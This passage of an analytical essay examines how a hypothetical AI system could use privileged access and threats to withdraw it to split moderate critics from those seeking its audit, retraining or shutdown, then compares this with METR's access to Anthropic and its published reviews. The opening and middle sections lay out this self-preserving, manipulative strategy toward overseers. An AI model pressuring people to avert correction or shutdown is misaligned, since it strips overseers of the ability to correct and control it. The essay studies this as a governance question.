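The AI's favors are worth little if another system offers the same thing. The association in the scenario could get fast service from a competing AI company, though it would have to pay to switch and retrain its staff. Only the first system could give it early notice of that system's changes. Inside information and influence over the system are therefore likely to restrain people best, because no competitor can supply them.

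The same distinction applies to a real organization, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens, which are credits for using their models. If one of the five cut it off, METR could still test the others' models. But only Anthropic can show METR the internal records of Anthropic's research.

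Mohseni found that competition between AIs can raise what humans receive, but only up to the value of their cooperation. If several AIs want to work with the same people and only one can, they bid against each other until those people receive that full value. The value falls as AIs become more independent. If the winning AI would lose 40 percent of its output without human help, bidding can raise the human share to 40 percent. If it would lose only 5 percent, the share can't exceed 5 percent, however many AIs compete. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or several AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, so a market with many products could have fewer real competitors than it seems to.

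### What happens to access if the opponents win?

The prospect of losing access deters opponents less if they would regain it by winning. In the AI's case, whether they would regain it depends on what they are asking for.

The doctors want an audit. If they get one by joining the campaigners and the AI stays in service, the AI can still take away their seat on the panel and their early notice of changes. That threat therefore still deters them from joining even if they are likely to win, unless the audit uncovers what the AI has been doing.

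If the opponents get the system retrained, the doctors can hope that the new version will treat them fairly. They then risk losing their access mainly if the campaign fails, so that access has to be worth more to them to deter them from joining. In the earlier example, with an even chance of success, it has to be worth twice as much.

A permanent shutdown, by contrast, takes the system away from every user, so the organizations that benefit most from it lose the most. They may oppose a shutdown campaign even if the AI doesn't threaten them. This suggests that an AI could most easily separate its moderate critics from people who want to shut it down, and would have the most difficulty separating them from people who want to replace it with something safer.

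### METR's access to Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave METR access that most of Anthropic's critics did not have. METR criticized the company before and after receiving it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of the problems METR saw was that a survey of how staff used the models gave little evidence about the overall risk.

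Anthropic still gave METR access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators spent eleven weeks there, ending on October 29, and together did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

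In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the arrangement covers six researchers, who have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed that review under earlier terms, although it did not redact anything.

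METR published its most detailed criticism, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on November 5. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains part of the disagreement. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

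Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, and did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

METR therefore had valuable access that Anthropic could end, and it still contradicted the company in public. This is evidence against privileged access silencing a critic, but weaker evidence on whether it divides critics from one another. In Lust-Okar's theory, a licensed party's main risk comes from acting with excluded groups, not from criticizing the government alone. METR wrote its reviews alone, and nothing in the published terms makes its access depend on avoiding other critics.

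Anthropic also has a reason to tolerate criticism from METR. It wants the public to believe METR's assessments, and few people would believe an evaluator that always agreed with the company. Albrecht similarly argued that tolerating critics made Mubarak's government look more democratic. An AI in the scenario might gain more from a mildly critical medical association than from a silent one.

Access can also separate critics when those who have it cannot share what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted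 material, but it could not show other critics much of its evidence. Critics with and without access may then find it hard to agree, even if they trust each other and nobody has threatened anyone.

Even so, at least one outsider did not turn against METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wished for fewer redactions but accepted them if the alternative was no report. An outsider in a democracy can at least ask the state to obtain what a company withholds, and Mowshowitz, taking up an idea from the writer Kelsey Piper, urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

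Others doubt that METR is independent enough for its criticism to mean much. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. The November reviews show that METR was willing to criticize Anthropic, but not whether it would have been harsher if it had nothing to lose.
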